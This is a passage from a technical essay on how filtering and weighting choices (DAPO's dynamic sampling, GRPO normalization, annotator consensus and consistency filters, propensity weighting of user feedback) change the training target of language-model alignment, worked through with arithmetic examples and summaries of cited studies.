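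### Why DAPO's filter barely changes the target

*DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls its filter dynamic sampling. The system generates a group of responses for each prompt, discards the group if the answers are all right or all wrong, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Very hard and very easy prompts make up a smaller share of the batch than of the dataset, so the filter seems to change the target population.

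It doesn't change the direction of the average policy gradient, however, because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. Let $g$ be the gradient from one group and $a$ the probability that a group is mixed, meaning that it contains both right and wrong answers. Since $g$ is zero for all other groups,

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = a\,\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{mixed}] + (1-a)\cdot 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{mixed}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{a}.$$

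The filter makes the average step longer without changing its direction, by a factor of $1/a$, where $a$ is the fraction of groups that give a signal. If 44% of groups give no signal, the step is about 1.8 times as long. DAPO's optimizer, AdamW, divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so this difference largely disappears.

Suppose half of the prompts have a 50% success rate and half have a 5% success rate. An unfiltered batch of 512 groups of eight contains about 254 mixed groups from the easier prompts and 86 from the harder ones. A filtered batch contains about 382 and 130. The ratio is 2.95 to 1 in both batches, so the filter doesn't change the relative influence of the two kinds of prompt. It does make each update less noisy, because the update averages over more useful groups.

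*Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) proves a similar result for individual responses. Deleting responses with zero advantage leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the code still divides by the original group size. Dividing by the number of remaining responses would change the weights.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) doesn't contradict this, because its proof of bias is about mixed groups. On a prompt with a 95% success rate, a right answer is 0.05 better than the average response, but its average measured advantage in mixed groups of eight is about 0.145 before the division. Right answers in unanimous groups have a measured advantage of zero, so the average over all groups is about 0.044, which is the true value times 7/8. Using the group's own average as the baseline shrinks every prompt's gradient by that same factor, so the direction of the overall gradient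 doesn't change.

Adding dynamic sampling raised DAPO's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 42% to 50%. If the filter doesn't change the target, the improvement probably came from less noisy updates. But filtering doesn't always help. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), GRPO averaged 71.2% on four mathematics benchmarks without such a filter and 70.6% with it. Comparing runs at the same number of updates also favors filtering, because a filtered run generates more responses per update, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that it may generate five times as many.

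### Where the invariance fails

The argument requires unanimous groups to contribute exactly nothing, which is not true if the objective includes a KL penalty. The penalty applies to every prompt, including those where all advantages are zero. If $k$ is the gradient of the penalty for one group, filtering changes the average step from $\mathbb{E}[g]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[k]$ to

$$\frac{1}{a}\Big(\mathbb{E}[g]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[k\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{mixed}}\big]\Big),$$

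where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{mixed}}$ is 1 for mixed groups and 0 for the rest. The penalty thus disappears from unanimous groups, and the model can drift further from the reference policy on prompts that it always or never solves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 problems for which 512 answers had been all right or all wrong. The reward signal vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. Entropy bonuses and other terms that don't depend on the advantage cause the same problem.

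DAPO has no KL penalty, but its reward includes a penalty for overlong responses. If all the answers in a group are right but some are overlong, the penalty would give the group nonzero advantages. DAPO still discards the group, because its published filter depends only on whether the answers are right. The model therefore learns to avoid overlong responses only from prompts where some of its sampled answers are right and others are wrong.

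Dividing by token counts can also break the invariance. DAPO's formula divides each group's total by the number of tokens in that group, so unanimous groups stay at zero and the argument still holds. If the code instead divides by the number of tokens in the whole batch, unanimous groups add to the divisor even though their advantages are zero, so a batch with many long responses in unanimous groups takes a smaller step. In very large batches, these fluctuations average out and only the overall step size differs, but in small batches they can change the relative weight of prompts.

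The invariance also depends on replacing a discarded group with a group from another prompt. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* instead describes dynamic sampling as generating responses to the same prompt until at least one is right and one is wrong. For a prompt with a 10% success rate, that takes about ten responses on average. Redrawing whole groups for the same prompt would divide the prompt's weight by its probability of producing a mixed group. With groups of eight, this would multiply the weight by about 3 at a 5% success rate and by almost exactly 1 at 50%. Together with GRPO's division, it would give the 5% prompt about 3.9 times the weight of the 50% prompt, close to what rejection sampling does.

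Bay and Yearick's simulation of DAPO appears to redraw groups for the same prompt. This simulated version improved on the hardest prompts faster than GRPO, but that result doesn't apply to DAPO's own rule.

### Filters that do change the mix of prompts

A filter with a success threshold discards groups that would have contributed to the gradient. In *ReNCE*, Zhang and Stratos (2026) sample eight responses per prompt and train on the prompt only if one to four are correct. They also permanently drop any prompt with more than 80% correct responses. They chose these rules to shift the training target toward harder prompts.

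With eight responses per prompt, the results of these rules depend partly on luck. A prompt with a true success rate of 25% has an 87% chance of passing the filter, and one with a rate of 75% has an 11% chance. The second prompt also has a 37% chance of permanent removal each time it comes up, and even a prompt with a 50% success rate has a 3.5% chance.

As published, the algorithm can also retire prompts that the model can't solve. It counts the responses that share the highest reward in the group, and a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. If all eight answers are wrong but correctly formatted, they all share the highest reward and the prompt counts as mastered.

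ReNCE averaged 63.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 61.8% for DAPO and 60.3% for GRPO. It also uses a different loss, so these scores don't isolate the filter's effect. However, Zhang and Stratos report that ReNCE works significantly better with the 50% limit than when it removes only the groups that give no signal.

Chakma and colleagues measured how unreliable such labels are. They called a prompt difficult if its success rate was at most 10%, and compared the sets of difficult prompts from two independent evaluations of the same model. With eight responses per prompt, they estimated that only 63% of the prompts in either set would be in both. Reaching 90% would take about 242 responses per prompt. They separately compared two rules for removing prompts, which eliminated 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal. The resulting models differed by less than one percentage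 point in accuracy on new problems, but the experiment couldn't reliably detect differences that small.

A team can save computation without changing the target by skipping prompts at random and giving the remaining ones more weight. *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) does this with inverse probability weighting. If it skips a prompt 70% of the time, it multiplies the prompt's gradient by $1/0.3$ when it does use it. The team knows the skipping probabilities exactly because it sets them. The drawback is again higher variance. When half of the prompts are eligible for skipping, the variance bound grows by a factor of up to 1.42 at skipping rates of up to 70%, and about 3 at 90%. Reweighting can't correct for permanently removing a prompt, because that prompt has no chance of being selected.

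### What changes when rewards come from preferences

All of these experiments used problems with checkable answers. A reward model instead scores each response on a continuous scale, and dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart the scores are. A group with scores of 2.0 and 2.1 gets the same advantages, −1 and +1, as a group with scores of −3 and 3. Prompts on which all responses are about equally good therefore count as much as prompts on which the responses differ greatly in quality.

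Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out where this leads by finding the policies at which GRPO training can settle. Standard RLHF reweights the reference policy by $\exp(r/\beta)$, but GRPO settles where

$$\pi(y \mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1-A(y)/\beta},$$

where $A(y)$ is the average normalized advantage of response $y$ in groups sampled from the same policy. With groups of two, $A(y)$ depends only on how often $y$ beats another response from the current policy. This resembles a Borda count, except that the alternatives come from the policy itself and not from a fixed dataset.

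Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and $\beta = 0.5$. The table shows how often the trained model gives the answer with the higher reward.

| Difference in reward | Standard RLHF | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 81% | 95% |
| 1 | 88% | 81% | 95% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 81% | 95% |

In a large group, the size of the reward difference between the two answers doesn't affect GRPO's result. The better answer's lead over the average and the standard deviation are both proportional to that difference, so dividing one by the other cancels it. When $\beta$ is small, the trained model produces the better answer almost every time, even if its reward is only slightly higher. At $\beta = 0.04$, a default in one common software library, the better answer's probability is at least 99.8% for very large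 groups.

If the scores vary because people disagree, the probability GRPO gives each answer with groups of two depends on how often that answer gets the higher score. With $\beta = 0.5$, the first answer's probability is 60% if it gets the higher score in 60% of comparisons, and 78% if it does so in 90%.

Dropping the division makes GRPO's reward term match that of standard RLHF, apart from a constant factor. The two methods still differ because GRPO's usual penalty has the gradient of a KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Vojnovic and Yun show that correcting the penalty as well gives the policy the standard RLHF form.

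The division can also change whose preferences prevail. In the earlier example, 90% of users slightly prefer one response and the other 10% find it offensive, so the average reward favors the alternative. If a single randomly chosen user scores each group, the division gives an offended user's scores the same influence on training as anyone else's. The majority then prevails, and GRPO learns to give the offensive response. This doesn't happen if a reward model first averages all users' rewards, because those averages favor the alternative.

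*AlphaBet* (2026) shows the same mechanism in a language model trained to estimate the probabilities of events, using rewards that are highest on average when the model reports its honest estimate. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 80%. With a squared-error reward, the pull toward higher forecasts when the event happens is a quarter as strong as the pull toward lower ones when it doesn't, but it occurs four times as often, so the two balance. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both pulls equally strong. Because the upward pull is still four times as frequent, the forecasts drift toward 100%. In the experiment, dividing did make the forecasts too extreme and worsened their scores. The model was still about as accurate at picking the most likely outcome, so a benchmark that measures only accuracy would have missed the change.

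*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) tested the division in a setting with a bonus for variety and on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of opinion-survey questions. With the bonus and groups of four, the division moved the point where training should settle from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained 9-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695. On GlobalOpinionQA, the division made no clear difference with groups of two and gave slightly worse results with groups of four (0.207 with the division and 0.181 without it, where lower is better).

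Dividing by the standard deviation may partly help users who are hard or easy to satisfy. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) considers three groups of users who approve of 90%, 50% and 10% of the model's responses. It objects that GRPO gives the first and last groups weaker training signals, since the average size of their advantages is only 60% of the middle group's. Without the division, it would be 36%. The paper proposes dividing by each user group's past standard deviation instead. In this example, that would equal the standard deviation of a large sample, so the imbalance would remain.

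DAPO's filter drops groups whose responses all get the same score, which rarely happens when the scores come from a reward model. A team might instead discard groups whose scores are nearly equal. This would change little if advantages weren't divided by the group's standard deviation, because those groups would have small advantages. The division makes their advantages as large as any other group's, so discarding them would remove a significant part of the training signal, including from prompts where the reward model gives responses similar scores but users might see a large difference.

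## Preference datasets: removing annotators and contested items

GRPO and DAPO work with scores assigned by a checker or a reward model. Teams also filter the human judgments that reward models learn from, usually because annotators disagree. They may drop items without unanimous labels, replace several labels with the majority choice, exclude annotators who contradict themselves, or keep only the comparisons where an existing reward model agrees with the human label. Unless the disagreement comes from mistakes, these filters change whose preferences the model learns, and often the mix of prompts too.

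How much data a consensus filter removes depends on the raters and the task. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark for reward models that judge text, images, video and audio, with three PhD students in computer science labeling each item. It discarded 23% of the items because their judging criteria were invalid, and then 15% because the students' preferences conflicted. By contrast, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses. At least two raters gave different scores for about 85% of the responses, so requiring full agreement would remove most of the dataset. These raters were a much more varied group than three PhD students, and they used a five-point scale, which gives more ways to disagree.

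*Omni-Reward* applies its filter to test data. A test set without contested items can't measure how well a reward model handles them. If a team filtered its training data the same way, the test would also miss the resulting damage.

### Three raters and a 60–40 split

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and three randomly chosen raters judge the pair. All three choose A with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, and all three choose B with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. The item therefore survives a unanimity filter 28% of the time, and 77% of the surviving labels favor A. In general, if a share $q$ prefers A, then

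$$\text{survival} = q^3+(1-q)^3, \qquad \text{A's share among survivors} = \frac{q^3}{q^3+(1-q)^3}.$$

The odds in favor of A are cubed, just as requiring two annotators to agree squares them. DPO amplifies this change. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would multiply the odds of A over B by about 190,000 relative to the reference policy, instead of by 58 with the original odds.

An item with a 95% majority passes the filter 86% of the time. If a dataset starts with equal numbers of 60–40 and 95–5 items, the 60–40 items make up a quarter of what remains. The filter removes most of the contested items and makes the majority look larger than it is on the rest.

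| Rule | A's share, 60–40 item | Items kept | A's share, 95–5 item | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three labels | 60% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Keep one label at random | 60% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Majority vote | 65% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Keep unanimous items | 77% | 28% | 99.99% | 86% |
| Keep if the first two agree, train on the third label | 60% | 52% | 95% | 90.5% |

The unanimity filter removes a larger share of the minority's labels. When 60% of raters prefer A and 40% prefer B, a label for B is kept only if both other raters also chose B, which happens 16% of the time, compared with 36% for a label for A. When the split is 95–5, a minority label is kept 1 time in 400.

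Majority voting keeps every item but discards the minority's labels on each one. It raises A's share to 65% with three raters and to 85% with 25. Collecting more labels per item therefore moves the result further from the true split, whereas it would move the result closer if all the labels were kept.

The last row of the table shows a way to remove contested items without distorting the labels. The first two raters decide whether an item stays, and the team trains only on the third rater's label. Because that label plays no part in the decision, it still favors A 60% of the time on the remaining items, and only the mix of prompts changes. The drawback is that the team uses two of the three labels only for filtering.

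If the question has a right answer, the same arithmetic shows an improvement. When each rater independently has a 60% chance of being right, majority voting raises the accuracy of the labels to 65%, and keeping only unanimous items raises it to 77%. As with accidentally flipped labels in DPO, it is impossible to tell from the labels alone which case applies.

Some apparent disagreement arises only because annotators must pick a single winner. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether responses were acceptable. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted more than one response, so naming one winner would discard another that most raters also accepted. They give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia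 was formed.

The 79% figure alone doesn't show that cultural viewpoints coexist, although Chua and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence that they do. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted each one independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses with majority support. The participants' written explanations are better evidence that some of the discarded responses reflected a coherent point of view.

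### Keeping pairs that a reward model agrees with

Collecting several labels for every item is expensive, so some teams use a reward model in place of the other raters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and kept 26 million to train a series of reward models.

In the first of two stages, human annotators verified labels under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and language models but were responsible for the final decision. Language models labeled further comparisons, using similar human-verified ones as examples. After eight rounds, this stage had produced about a million comparisons.

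The second stage involved no human annotation. The team kept a comparison if the best reward model from the first stage gave its existing label a probability above 50%. Otherwise, a group of language models decided, again with human-verified examples. The team also trained a separate reward model on the human-verified data alone and used it in a second agreement filter.

On a 60–40 item, this kind of filter can be more severe than requiring unanimity. If the reward model correctly predicts that 60% of people prefer A, the filter keeps every label for A and sends every label for B to the language models. If they also favor A, the filter discards every label for B, and A's share rises to 100%. This is an extreme case of weighting a comparison by its label. Liu and colleagues also tried reversing the labels on discarded comparisons and adding them back, which would turn votes for B into votes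 for A. This raised their 8-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6.

There is good evidence that many of the removed labels were wrong. In an experiment on an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons didn't improve on the initial reward model, while adding filtered ones did. In a test of one round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, and those who followed the full protocol with its tools improved it by 3.2. Looking things up helps annotators find factual errors or broken code, but it can't settle a difference in taste.

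The team also reserved the originally human-labeled comparisons for the first stage, so the automatic filter in the second stage dealt mainly with machine-generated labels. The filter is therefore less likely to have removed many people's sincere opinions than if it had been applied to human labels.

The finished model predicts human choices better than the previous version of the same size, scoring 77.3% compared with 62.2% on a benchmark of real human preferences. But accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward. When people prefer response A to B 60% of the time, a model that gives A a 60% chance and one that gives it 99.9% are equally accurate, even though they would train very different policies.

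Requiring several reward models to agree may not protect against the biases of any one of them, because the others may share those biases. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models' scores for possible answers to American opinion survey questions with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they largely agreed on which groups they matched better, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If reward models share the same leanings, a label from a poorly matched group could fail several checks for the same reason. However, the study scored survey answers rather than filtering chat data, and it did not measure which groups' labels such a filter removes.

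### What happens to a model when disagreement disappears

Ali and colleagues tested several ways of handling disagreement among raters by training models on the resulting datasets. The prompts all concerned gender. Each of the 1,095 participants rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. Each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters. The researchers trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and used DPO when comparing filters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers from 0 to 1.

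| How the researchers handled the ratings | Approximate amount of data | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Kept all ratings | 5,475 ratings | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each response | 1,761 responses | 0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | 1,761 responses | 0.158 |
| Took one rater's rating | 1,761 responses | 0.146 |
| Kept only responses with full agreement | 260 responses | 0.039 |

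The last amount is an estimate based on the 85% disagreement rate, because the supplement reports only that full consensus leaves fewer examples. The reductions are averages over the seven models.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting and consensus filters suppress minority perspectives. Keeping all ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as full consensus. But it also gave about three times as many labels as majority voting and about 20 times as many as full consensus. A fairer test of the consensus filter would compare it with 260 responses chosen at random.

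The other results suggest that suppressing minority ratings is not the main reason majority voting did worse. Picking one rater's rating at random keeps minority ratings in the same proportion as the full data, so it should have done better than majority voting if suppression were the main problem, but it did slightly worse. Averaging also hides disagreement completely, since a "strongly agree" and a "strongly disagree" become "neutral". Yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating, with no more examples than majority voting.

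A simpler explanation is that averaging and keeping all ratings both use every rater's information, while the other methods discard some of it. Majority voting is especially wasteful on a five-point scale, because three raters can give three different scores. The researchers broke such ties at random, which amounted to using one rater's score.

A similar problem affects their comparison of rating scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a two-point scale. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it also removed data, probably including many borderline cases.

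The demographic comparisons are easier to interpret because the researchers used the same number of ratings from each group. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. For emotional awareness, conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating were 27% higher than liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% higher than White participants'. The researchers then trained separate models on each group's ratings.

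| Training data compared | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' ratings minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

So the choice of annotators affects the finished model. These comparisons replace all of one group's ratings with another's, so removing a few annotators would probably have a smaller effect.

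These differences depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgments of toxicity and emotional awareness, which agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time on 50 responses. A model trained on Black participants' ratings may have learned a style that those participants consider emotionally aware but GPT-4o-mini doesn't. A larger reduction in toxicity also doesn't show that a model better matches what the raters, or any minority among them, wanted. To measure that, the researchers would have to ask members of each group to judge the trained models.

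### Excluding inconsistent raters

Some disagreement appears to be noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, so teams should check whether a label expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They analyzed two datasets in which individual annotators had rated identical or similar items. One annotator scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored the harmfulness of two descriptions of the same way to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

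Ghafouri and colleagues divide responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference. People form a constructed preference on the spot, so it depends on what happens to catch their attention. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or careless reading. Only the fourth type, a genuine preference, is stable enough to use without reservations. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight non-attitudes but keep genuine disagreements.

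They applied these categories to 44 cases in which an annotator had given the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected these cases for inconsistency, so the figures don't measure how common non-attitudes are among all labels.

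In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, excluding highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators also rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. The paper's abstract presents this difference as the shift that filtering causes, but if the two halves contributed the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only 6.6 points.

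Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close decisions, but it wouldn't tend to make the ratings stricter. This filter therefore changes the standard of harm as well as reducing noise. Ghafouri and colleagues take the connection between inconsistency and leniency as evidence that errors don't average out, but the limits of the scale could produce the same connection. An annotator who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to vary, while an equally careless annotator who rates them near 60 can vary by 40 points in either direction. A consistency filter would then favor strict annotators even if they were no more careful.

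Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the filter probably didn't single out any of the measured groups. But this also means that checking the remaining annotators' demographics might not reveal that the labels had become noticeably stricter.

Excluding inconsistent raters can also remove people with mild preferences. Suppose 80% of raters mildly prefer A and choose it 65% of the time, while the other 20% strongly prefer B and choose A only 5% of the time. Overall, A gets 53% of the labels. A team then asks every rater about a similar pair twice and excludes those who change their answer. Raters in the mild group pass with probability 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%, and those in the strong group with probability 90.5%. The strong group's share of raters rises from 20% to 29%, and A's share of the labels falls to 47%, so most labels now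 favor B.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the annotators in this example who changed their answers did so because their reward gap was small, not because they were careless. The filter gives more weight to people with strong preferences, which some teams might want. Here it also moves the result toward B, whose average reward is higher by about 0.09. But a team that thought it was removing noise would give those people extra weight without knowing it.

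Consistency checks also can't detect when raters understand the question differently. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who always takes it to mean supportive would both pass. To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods, such as interviews and statistical comparisons of how groups use the same question. They also say it is an open question whether removing inconsistent raters improves reward models.

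### When exclusion is legitimate

A team that could identify noise perfectly would still have to decide whose genuine preferences to use, and that decision depends on why it asked annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can have.

When annotators serve as an extension of the designers, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to consider. The team may then remove annotators who diverge too far from that judgment, because their labels don't serve this purpose. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, where the researchers used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when hiring labelers. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers was therefore measured in a group selected partly for agreeing with the researchers.

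The right choice of annotators depends on the type of question. If the question is factual, such as whether a medication dose is correct, a team should choose people who know the subject and may exclude those who don't. Agreement between annotators is then a reasonable sign of quality, and majority voting can be appropriate. If the question is what a community considers offensive, the spread of opinion is itself evidence. For these questions, Coyne recommends a representative pool or people who know the community's views well, warns against selecting annotators for agreement, and prefers recording the percentage on each side to recording only the majority answer.

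In the third role, authority, the annotators' decisions bind the developer because the annotators represent the public. Coyne suggests this role for politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should take a stance or decline to answer. Removing annotators for disagreeing with the designers, or with each other, would destroy the reason for deferring to them. Majority rule can still be legitimate, as it is in elections, though Coyne notes that its justification is stronger when people who lose one vote can win others. That justification is weaker if the same minority loses on every prompt.

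Whether the filters above are appropriate depends on which of these roles annotators play. Dropping contested items makes sense for factual questions if those items are mostly errors. It makes little sense for questions about offensiveness, because the contested items show where the community is divided. Inconsistency is a good reason to trust an annotator less on a factual question, but voters who change their minds should still be counted, and so should community members with mild preferences.

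Removing people who didn't read the question is easier to defend in every role. Ali and colleagues excluded about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing a 15-minute task in under five minutes, or giving the same rating on all five dimensions. These rules concern effort more than opinion, although the last one also depends on the ratings. Coyne cites a similar choice at Anthropic, where researchers on a 2022 project didn't filter workers by agreement but banned a few for very poor work.

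Coyne also describes a failure called misattribution, in which a developer's public account of its annotators doesn't match how it selected and used them. For example, a company might remove annotators who disagreed with its staff, then say that its model reflects the public's values. The company's own judgment would have changed the training target without disclosure, while the public appeared responsible for the result.

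One comparison often mixes several questions. An annotator may prefer a response because it is correct, polite and short, and a single label doesn't show which of these mattered. Coyne recommends collecting a separate judgment for each quality and using the role that suits it. A team could then filter factual errors strictly without applying the same filter to matters of taste. It would still have to decide how much each quality counts, which Coyne leaves open.

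### Weighting annotators to match a population

A team that wants labels to represent a population can give underrepresented annotators more weight instead of removing anyone. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts survey weighting to annotators. Each annotator's weight is their group's share of the population divided by that group's share of the annotators.

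In their example, the population is split equally between two types of people, but type A provides six of every nine labels and type B provides three. The weights are 0.75 for type A and 1.5 for type B. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the team can multiply both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2, and include each of type B's labels twice.

They tested this with two types of simulated annotators, who labeled 3,000 real tweets as offensive or not. Type B was more likely than type A to find a tweet offensive. They then trained RoBERTa, an earlier language model, to predict the labels, and measured its calibration, meaning how closely its predicted probability matched the share of people who called a tweet offensive. Training on the unbalanced labels made calibration worse, and the effect was larger when the two types differed more. Duplicating type B's labels removed nearly all of this effect.

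Accuracy hardly differed between the balanced and unbalanced datasets. It depends only on which answer the model rates as more likely, so, like the reward model's benchmark scores, it didn't reflect a change in the model's estimate of how many people would choose that answer. The results were less clear for hate speech, which was rare in the data. Copying labels didn't help on the full set of tweets, but there were signs that it helped on ambiguous ones.

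Copying a label adds no new information, so this method increases the variance, as inverse propensity weights do. In the example with nine labels, the weighted labels are about as precise as eight unweighted ones. The loss is much larger if a group makes up 20% of the population but only 10 of 1,000 annotators. Each of the ten then gets a weight of 20, and the whole pool is about as precise as 215 equally weighted people. Weighting cannot represent a group that a filter has removed entirely, or users who never give feedback.

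In the tweet experiment, each tweet had at least nine labels, so copying some of them changed the observed split on that tweet. But most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so copying it leaves the pair's observed split unchanged. The copies then matter only if the model applies what it learns from one prompt to others, and their effect could fade in long training, as the effect of other weights can in DPO.

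The choice of groups also matters. Within the groups that Ali and colleagues compared, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People of the same gender, politics or ethnicity often disagreed, so annotators who match the population on these traits may still not match its opinions.

Weighting also can't recover a preference for a response that annotators were never shown. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found much more variation in their preferences than in the responses of 21 leading language models. When people with very different values choose between nearly identical responses, their labels contain little information about how they differ.

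## User feedback: propensity weights and doubly robust training

A team can weight paid annotators to match a population because it knows who they are and chooses what they judge, but chatbot users decide whether to react to a response. The few who vote on an answer, copy it or complain about it may differ from everyone else. If the team can estimate each user's chance of reacting, it can use that chance as a propensity score and weight each reaction by its inverse, as analysts do in medical studies. Users who were very unlikely to react get very large weights, and capping those weights makes their preferences count for less.

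### Who reacts, and how to weight the reactions

*WildFeedback* (2024) builds a preference dataset from users' remarks in real conversations with chatbots. It reports that dissatisfied users are more likely to give feedback, so such data may contain too many complaints. Data on which answers users copy has the opposite bias, because people rarely copy an answer they consider useless. Copying also depends on the task. According to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), users may copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy a reply in an open-ended conversation, whether or not they liked it.

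An overlapping team, Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM* (2026), calls learning from this kind of data observational reward modeling. The usual alternative is experimental data, which comes from annotators working under controlled and costly conditions. If $e_i$ is the estimated chance that user $i$ reacts, inverse weighting minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{O_i}{e_i}\,\ell_i,$$

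where $O_i$ is 1 if the user reacted and 0 otherwise, and $\ell_i$ is the reward model's loss on that user's label. As in medical studies, this equals the loss over all $N$ users on average only if every user has some chance of reacting and, among users with the same estimated chance, reacting is unrelated to preference.

### A group that rarely votes

Suppose 100,000 users see the same two responses, A and B. Frequent voters make up 80% of them and vote 10% of the time. Rare voters make up the other 20% and vote 0.5% of the time. The team receives about 8,000 votes from frequent voters and 100 from rare voters. If 45% of frequent voters and 90% of rare voters prefer A, then 54% of all users prefer A.

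| Weights | Weight per vote (frequent, rare) | Rare voters' share | Estimated preference for A | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1.2% | 45.6% | 0.55 points |
| Capped at 50 | 10, 50 | 5.9% | 47.6% | 0.55 points |
| Full | 10, 200 | 20% | 54.0% | 0.75 points |

Only the full weights give the right winner. The cap reduces the standard error by 0.2 points but moves the estimate 6.4 points away from the truth. The capped estimate implicitly targets a population in which about 6% of users are rare voters. The cap is easier to defend when data are scarce. With 1,000 users instead of 100,000, rare voters would cast one vote in total on average, with a 37% chance of casting none.

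The full weights can also be wrong, because they can't represent people who never vote. Suppose half of the rare voters never vote and the other half vote 1% of the time. The group's average is still 0.5%, so its weight is still 200. If 90% of those who sometimes vote prefer A but only 20% of the silent half do, the true overall share is 47% and B should win. The weighted estimate is still 54%, because it applies the voters' preferences to the whole group. The error can't be detected from the votes, and a larger weight would only count the same voters more heavily.

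Another problem arises when a user's opinion affects whether they react, as in *WildFeedback*. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with a response, and that 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied ones react. Satisfied users then account for only 32% of the reactions. If the team knows nothing else about its users, it estimates the same 4.4% chance of reacting for everyone and gives every reaction the same weight, so the satisfied share remains 32%. The correct weights would be 50 for a satisfied user and 10 for a dissatisfied one, but to calculate them the team would need to know how many of the silent users were satisfied, which is what it was trying to find out.

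### Copies without inverse weights

Copies are harder to use than votes because they never show that someone disliked a response. A user who didn't copy it may have disliked it or may simply have had no reason to copy it. ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, models these possibilities separately. A copy occurs only if the user likes the response and also acts. Let $y$ be the probability of liking it and $t$ the probability of acting. If there was no copy, the probability that the user liked the response anyway is

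$$\phi = \frac{y\,(1-t)}{1-y\,t}.$$

Suppose 60% of users like a response. If those users copy it half the time, as they might with a factual answer, then $\phi$, the probability that a user who didn't copy the response liked it, is 43%, so not copying is some evidence of dislike. If they copy it only 5% of the time, as they might in a casual conversation, $\phi$ is 59%, and not copying is almost no evidence of dislike.

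The reward model's loss is then

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Big[q_i\log \hat{y}_i+(1-q_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i)\Big],$$

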